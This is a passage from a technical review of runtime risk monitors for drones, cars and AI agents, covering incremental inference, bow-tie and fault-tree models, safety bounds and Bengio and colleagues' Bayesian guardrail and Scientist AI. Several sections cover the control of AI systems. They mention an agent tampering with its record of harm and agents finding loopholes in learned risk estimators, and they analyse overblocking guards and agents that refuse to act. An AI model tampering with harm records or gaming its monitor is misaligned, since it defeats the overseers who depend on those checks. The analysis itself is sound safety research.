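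The error matters most for rare harms. Suppose the monitor for the seven-drone swarm used the same limit, and the probability that two drones are too close rose from 0 to 0.003 for every pair. No change would be large enough to trigger an update, so the monitor would still report a risk of zero, whereas the product formula gives 0.061. A limit on relative change, such as 10 per cent of the old value, would suit small risks better but trigger more updates.

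Stored results also take up memory. On the New York grid, each contains 40,000 numbers, or 320 kB at eight bytes per number. In a synthetic test with 2,000 signals and 100,000 combinations, dividing the signals into more groups made updates faster but the circuit larger and deeper. A small onboard computer may not have enough memory for the fastest arrangement.

Storing results helps least when many inputs change at once. For example, if the drones lose satellite navigation, all their positions become less certain, and little of the earlier calculation remains valid. In New York, updates took longer whenever new vessel data arrived. Vessel positions change less often than drone positions, so they are probably further from the circuit's output, where a change affects more stored results.

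The swarm simulation suggests that updates are also slower when drones are close together. The distances changed most often when drones flew to similar areas or returned to the parking area, and the running time rose with the number of signals in the fast group.

### Updates with a proven time bound

Older methods guarantee fast updates for some models. *Logarithmic-Time Updates and Queries in Probabilistic Networks*, by Delcher, Grove and colleagues, gives the example of a power-plant monitor that repeatedly reads sensors and computes the probability of failure at certain sites. In a tree-shaped Bayesian network with N variables, the standard method takes time proportional to N for either the update or the query. Their method takes time proportional to log N for each, even in the worst case.

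Before deployment, the program builds a series of progressively smaller trees. At each stage it removes about half of the leaves along with their parents, and adjusts the remaining probability tables so that the other variables keep the same distribution. A new reading requires only a few changes at each stage. A tree with a thousand leaves has about ten stages, even if the tree is a long chain. On a protein model with 600 variables, updates were about ten times as fast as with the standard method.

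*Adaptive Inference on General Graphical Models* (Acar, Ihler and colleagues, 2012) extends this approach to graphs with cycles. The method can also add or remove links between variables, which a traffic monitor would need to do when two vehicles begin to interact. It groups the variables into nested clusters and stores a table for each. A change affects only the clusters that contain it, and the expected number of these grows logarithmically with the size of the graph. But a cluster's table grows exponentially with the number of variables on the cluster's boundary, so the method has much the same limitation as junction trees.

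No method can perform every update in polynomial time on every model unless the solutions of a logical formula can be counted in polynomial time. Suppose a program starts with a formula that has no clauses, which every assignment satisfies, and adds clauses one at a time. If it could update the exact probability that the formula is satisfied in polynomial time after each addition, it could also count the complete formula's solutions in polynomial time, which is a #P-hard problem.

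Reactive Circuits come with no worst-case bound on update time. In a circuit with a fixed structure, the slowest update affects every stored result and takes at least as long as a full evaluation. If a full evaluation fits within the latency budget, the monitor can meet its deadline without storing results, although storing them still saves energy and leaves processor time for other tasks. Otherwise, the monitor will miss its deadline whenever enough inputs change together.

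Rearranging the circuit during operation makes it harder to bound update time, because the rearrangement itself takes time and changes the number of operations in later updates. Resin also lets designers move signals between groups by hand, so they could choose an arrangement from recorded flights, keep it fixed during operation and analyse the worst-case execution time of a full evaluation. They would then know the longest an update can take, but the monitor would no longer adapt to changing rates.

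## Monitors that answer a smaller question or give a bound

If a monitor cannot evaluate the full model within the latency budget, the designer can have it use a very small model that covers a few hazards chosen in advance, or compute only an upper bound on the risk. The small model may omit the hazard that causes the accident, and a conservative bound may lead the monitor to stop a machine that is in no danger.

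### Rates from a bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers draw bow-tie diagrams to show how an everyday event can turn into an accident. Threats are on the left, the top event (the moment when control is lost) is in the middle, and consequences are on the right. Barriers along the paths between them can stop the sequence of events. In ReSonAte, Hartsell and colleagues give each threat a rate and each barrier a probability of success, both of which can depend on the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

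Their main example is a simulated car in a town. The threats are crossing pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car, and the top event is approaching an obstruction too fast. Automatic emergency braking is the last barrier before a collision. In a known state,

collision rate = (pedestrian rate + vehicle rate) × (1 − driving success) × (1 − braking success)

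Suppose the car meets a pedestrian every two minutes and a slow vehicle every minute, the neural network handles 90 per cent of these encounters, and braking prevents 80 per cent of the remaining collisions. The collision rate is then 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 per minute. If blurred cameras reduce the network's success rate to 60 per cent, the collision rate rises to 0.12. If the radar that triggers the brakes also fails, it rises to 0.6.

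This takes a few operations because the state is known. With ten unknown yes-or-no conditions, it would take 1,024 evaluations, which Hartsell and colleagues avoid by assuming that the monitor receives the exact environmental conditions.

Hartsell and colleagues estimate each barrier's success from simulations that contain only one threat. If the top event occurs in k of the n scenes with a given condition, the estimate is 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2). For slow vehicles they ran 300 scenes and used seven conditions: blur and occlusion in each of three cameras, and the output of a detector for unfamiliar images. The six yes-or-no conditions alone have 64 combinations, too many to estimate separately from 300 scenes, so they estimate the effect of each condition separately and multiply the results, assuming independence. The resulting "probability" can exceed 1. If a barrier works 80 per cent of the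 time overall, and 95 per cent under each of two favourable conditions, their formula gives 0.95 × 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.13.

Barriers must also fail independently once the state is known. Suppose the neural network and the brakes each fail with probability 0.1, so the model puts the probability that both fail at 0.01. If half of each barrier's failures come from a shared power fault that the state does not include, the true probability is about 0.053.

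### Testing ReSonAte

Across 608 simulated runs, the car had an average of 0.829 collisions per minute. Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's changing estimate with a constant rate of 0.829, which a designer could have known only after the runs. The log-likelihood was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the constant rate, so ReSonAte gave the outcome of a typical run about 5 per cent more probability. Its estimates closely matched the observed collision rate up to about one per minute and were too high above that. Such frequent collisions provide plenty of data, but real accidents are rare. Hartsell and colleagues suggest steering the simulations towards rare dangerous situations, but had not yet done so.

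The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds on average, but it relies on other monitors for its inputs:

| Software running | Average time per cycle |
|---|---|
| Neural network that drives the car | 24 ms |
| The same, with monitors for blur, occlusion and unfamiliar images | 217 ms |
| The same, with ReSonAte added | 218 ms |

The complete system's average running time would therefore exceed a 100-millisecond deadline, even on the desktop computer with four graphics cards used in the tests. A faster risk calculation would make almost no difference.

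ReSonAte can estimate how often the listed consequences will occur in current conditions, but not whether the pedestrian now at the kerb will step out, because its model has no variable for that pedestrian. It also doesn't cover combinations of threats, or hazards missing from its bow-tie diagrams. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that these diagrams cannot express complex interactions, but consider them sufficient for many common hazards.

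### A fault tree for valet parking

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance build a Bayesian network from the safety analysis of a self-parking car. Their example hazard is a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They proceed as follows:

1. List the events that lead to the hazard and those that follow from it.
2. Arrange the events in a fault tree, which links them with AND and OR gates.
3. Turn each event into a node of the network and each gate into a probability table. Experts supply the other numbers, which simulation data can refine.
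4. During operation, enter the current weather, light, road surface and speed as evidence.

Unlike a bow-tie diagram, the network can represent a shared cause, such as fog that affects two events. It also works if a sensor fails to report.

The network estimates how much the safety case for the car's object detector can be trusted in the current conditions. It combines the quality of the training data, the detector's robustness and the adequacy of its tests. To measure robustness, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance switch off random parts of the detector and see how much its output varies. Doing this during operation would require running the detector several times for each estimate. The network does not estimate the probability of hitting someone in the next two seconds, which would require variables for positions and movements.

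Some of the inputs are crude. The score for training data is the share of samples that show relevant situations, so a thousand nearly identical images of one such situation would score a perfect 1. Operating limits learned from simulations also need checking. One learned rule for speeds above 57 km/h in heavy rain has the visibility limit backwards, because it accepts visibility up to 2,615 metres and rejects anything better.

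Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the monitor in a driving simulator but did not report its accuracy or running time. Their work therefore shows how to derive a network from a hazard analysis, but not whether its confidence score predicts detection failures.

### Safety bounds without a full posterior

Some newer methods bound the probability of harm without computing the probability of each hidden state. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* uses an upper bound p on the probability that the observations occur and the system later becomes unsafe, and a lower bound q on the probability of the observations. The risk given the observations is then at most p / q. For example, if p = 0.0004 and q = 0.02, the risk is at most 0.02. If the method can only guarantee q = 0.0002, the ratio is 2, which is useless as a bound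 because no probability exceeds 1.

Before deployment, an optimisation program finds a function that bounds the risk from each state onwards. When an observation arrives, the monitor works backwards from it to the start of the run and updates both bounds. This calculation takes longer as observations accumulate. Across nine test systems on a laptop, it took at most 0.05 seconds with two observations and between 0.21 and 5.62 seconds with five. In one test, the guaranteed probability of safety rose from 0.504 to 0.963 after five observations, and in another it fell from 0.704 to 0.124. A low guaranteed probability can mean that the system is in danger or that the bound is loose.

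The method requires a known model of the system's dynamics and the distribution of its disturbances. It also assumes that each observation places the state in some set with certainty, so it does not directly apply to a detector that sometimes misses people.

*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a single estimate of the state and an error margin calibrated by conformal prediction. The controller treats obstacles as larger by that margin. Under the theorem's assumptions, the true state then avoids the obstacles for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. The designer fixes α in advance, so this guarantee is not a risk estimate that changes with each reading.

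Such guarantees can cover less than they appear to. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) uses 100 calibration robots to limit how often a damaged robot chooses a route it cannot complete. The limit is an average over all missions, including those in which the robot defaults to a safe option. With a limit of 5 per cent, a robot that attempts only a tenth of its missions could choose an impossible route in half of those attempts. The limit also does not bound the probability of a fall.

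When a monitor waits for intermittent data, its forecast quickly becomes uncertain and has to cover the worst case. Better data can make the forecast less conservative. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) lets the monitor choose which sensor to query next, based on how much the reading should reduce uncertainty about safety over the next k steps.

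### A bound over theories of the world

All these methods require the designer to choose a model or a calibration set. For a general AI agent that can take almost any action, nobody knows the right model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers many theories, each of which is a complete probability model of the data. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data so far. The paper aims to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

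Suppose that three theories about a landing zone started out equally likely, and that the data have since changed their probabilities:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm if the drone lands | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| B | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.00098 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.0024, below the drone's threshold of 0.005. The first bound instead uses the risk under the theory with the largest product. Here that theory is B, and the risk if B is true is 0.02, so the monitor blocks the landing.

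The bound is valid once the true theory has the highest posterior. The selected theory's posterior is then no larger than the true theory's, but its product is at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as large too. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory eventually gains the highest posterior and keeps it, but Bengio and colleagues give no general limit on how long this takes. It could take very long for rare harms. Suppose two theories start at equal odds, one with a harm rate of 0.001 per landing and the other with a rate of 0.02. If the lower rate is true, it takes about 430 landings on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favor. For rates of 1 in a million and 20 in a million, it takes about 430,000.

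An agent's observations depend on its own earlier actions, so they are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that misleading evidence is rarely strong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. In the example, each prior is 1/3, so with δ = 0.01 there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below 1/300.

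This leads to two bounds. The weaker one is the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior, which gives 0.00098 × 300 = 0.29. The stronger one is the highest risk among the theories whose posterior is at least α times the sum of their own posterior and all higher ones. With α = 0.003, those theories are A and B, and the bound is 0.02.

| Bound | Data | When it holds | Main drawback |
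|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product | Independent draws from one distribution, with no two theories identical | Always, after enough data | Nobody knows how much data is enough |
| Largest product, divided by δ × prior | Any | At all times, with probability at least 1 − δ | Can exceed 1 |
| Highest risk among plausible theories | Any | At all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is below δ × prior | One alarming theory can block an action |

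All three require a countable list of theories that includes the true one with a positive prior. If the true theory is missing, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. The posterior then swings back and forth for ever, at times putting almost all the probability on one theory and at times on the other. A smaller prior on the true theory also requires a smaller α. If the true theory is one of a million equally likely ones, 99 per cent confidence requires α below one in a hundred million. In the landing example, C would then stay in the set and the bound would be 0.5.

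An earlier safety guarantee for robots that infer the intentions of people nearby had a similar condition, according to *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026). The robot always had to assign some minimum probability to a hypothesis consistent with what the person actually does. The 2026 method gives a probabilistic guarantee without this condition.

An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. A theory about actual harm and one about recorded harm make the same predictions while the record is accurate, so data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the plausible set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering itself as harm, the bound can block the first attempt to tamper.

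### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten random yes-or-no features visible to the agent. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no weights determines which features add to the average reward, so there are 1,024 theories, one for each possible list. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, which makes the most rewarding arms the most dangerous. Each guardrail blocks actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold. The tests covered 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

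Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, though it allowed almost none at a low threshold. If every action carried a risk of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93 per cent. Risk would also accumulate under the landing drone's threshold of 0.005, which would allow a total risk of about 12 per cent over 25 actions.

The results for the plausible-set bound depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average risk over all theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the bound to the average in practice.

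With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proof gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and 90 per cent confidence requires an α of about 0.0001. In the tests, the bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the proof guarantees. But when the true risk was 0.5, the bound was usually too low if α was large.

### Computing the bound

A program can update 1,024 theories one by one. Thirty yes-or-no weights would give about a billion theories, and a hundred would give more than any computer could list. Bengio and colleagues list computing the posterior efficiently as one of six open problems. They suggest training a neural network to approximate it, perhaps with help from sampling. As with other learned approximations, testing would not bound the error on a particular input. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the learned risk estimator.

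Finding the cautious theory is another open problem. The theory with the largest product is the most probable one given the data and the assumption that harm occurs. If several variables specify a theory and others are hidden, finding the most probable theory is a marginal MAP problem, which is harder in general than computing a posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues consider the plausible set much harder to approximate than the posterior. The stronger bound therefore does not avoid the intractability of exact inference.

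### From the oracle to Scientist AI

The same line of research led to Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. Conditional probabilities are unreliable when the condition is very improbable, so the guardrail could also reject questions that depend on such a condition. A vehicle monitor could not copy this rule directly, because any complete set of readings from many sensors is improbable.

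*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to approximate the posterior over statements in natural language. The network can answer directly, or more slowly by averaging over several proposed explanations. The paper's guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without an action. An action that raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 10, while one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.25 multiplies them by only 1.33. The second action is therefore more likely to pass, even though it adds more to the probability of harm.

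The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues says that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.001. Bengio and colleagues do not measure either number, but they argue that both are small. They expect a small share because a predictor can be dangerous only through a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, and a small factor because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

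The theorem covers harms that require many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones. It excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It usually doesn't cover a drone landing on someone after one mistaken estimate, so it offers little assurance for the monitors discussed so far. Safety is also relative to the posterior, which may miss a hazard absent from the data. In response to the objection that exact inference is intractable, Bengio and colleagues propose safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is high. They add that approximation errors do not in themselves give the predictor a motive to cause harm, which addresses deception but not inaccurate risk estimates.

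LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, still presents it as an ideal guardrail for frontier AI systems. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is to build a tool that can be attached to existing models.

### The cost of never being wrong

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a general reason to expect overblocking, although it does not address the Bayesian bound directly. If a language model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

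The proof requires outputs of unlimited length, so it does not apply to a drone with a fixed list of commands and situations. It also does not rule out guards that accept a small probability of error, and it gives no estimate of how often errors occur. Blocking can itself be dangerous, because a drone that never gets permission to land will eventually run out of battery.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) replaces exact risk, which takes too much computation to calculate for every action, with an upper bound. The paper raises two problems with this approach. The agent may refuse to act if no safer alternative is available. Ordinary conformal calibration also generally stops being valid if the agent's behaviour depends on the bound, because new situations no longer resemble the calibration data.

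### Measuring omissions and needless alarms

The designer can estimate how much a small model omits by collecting accidents and near misses that were not used to build it, and checking whether the model contains a path to each one. If the model covers all of 300 independent incidents, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it omits the causes of fewer than 1 per cent of such incidents. A standard estimate of the chance that the next incident will have an entirely new cause is the share of incidents whose cause appears only once, so 8 such incidents out of 200 give a chance of about 4 per cent.

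Needless alarms are harder to count, because an alarm can be right even if nothing would have happened. At a risk of 0.005, 199 of 200 landings are harmless on average. The designer should therefore simulate the blocked landings and compare their rate of harm with the threshold. If only 1 in 10,000 causes harm, the monitor is far too cautious. If the simulator's probabilities are known, the designer can also compare the bound with the true risk in each situation, as Bengio and colleagues did.

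An operator can compare the two kinds of error by deciding how many needless aborts are as bad as one missed harmful landing. Suppose that in 10,000 landings, a small model misses two harmful ones and causes 50 needless aborts, while a cautious bound misses none but causes 3,000 needless aborts, 200 of them because its answer arrives late. If a harm is 200 times as bad as an abort, the small model's errors are as bad as 450 aborts, and the bound's are as bad as 3,000. The bound is better only if a harm is more than 1,475 times as bad as an abort. That threshold is uncertain because a count of two misses is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 10,000 landings.
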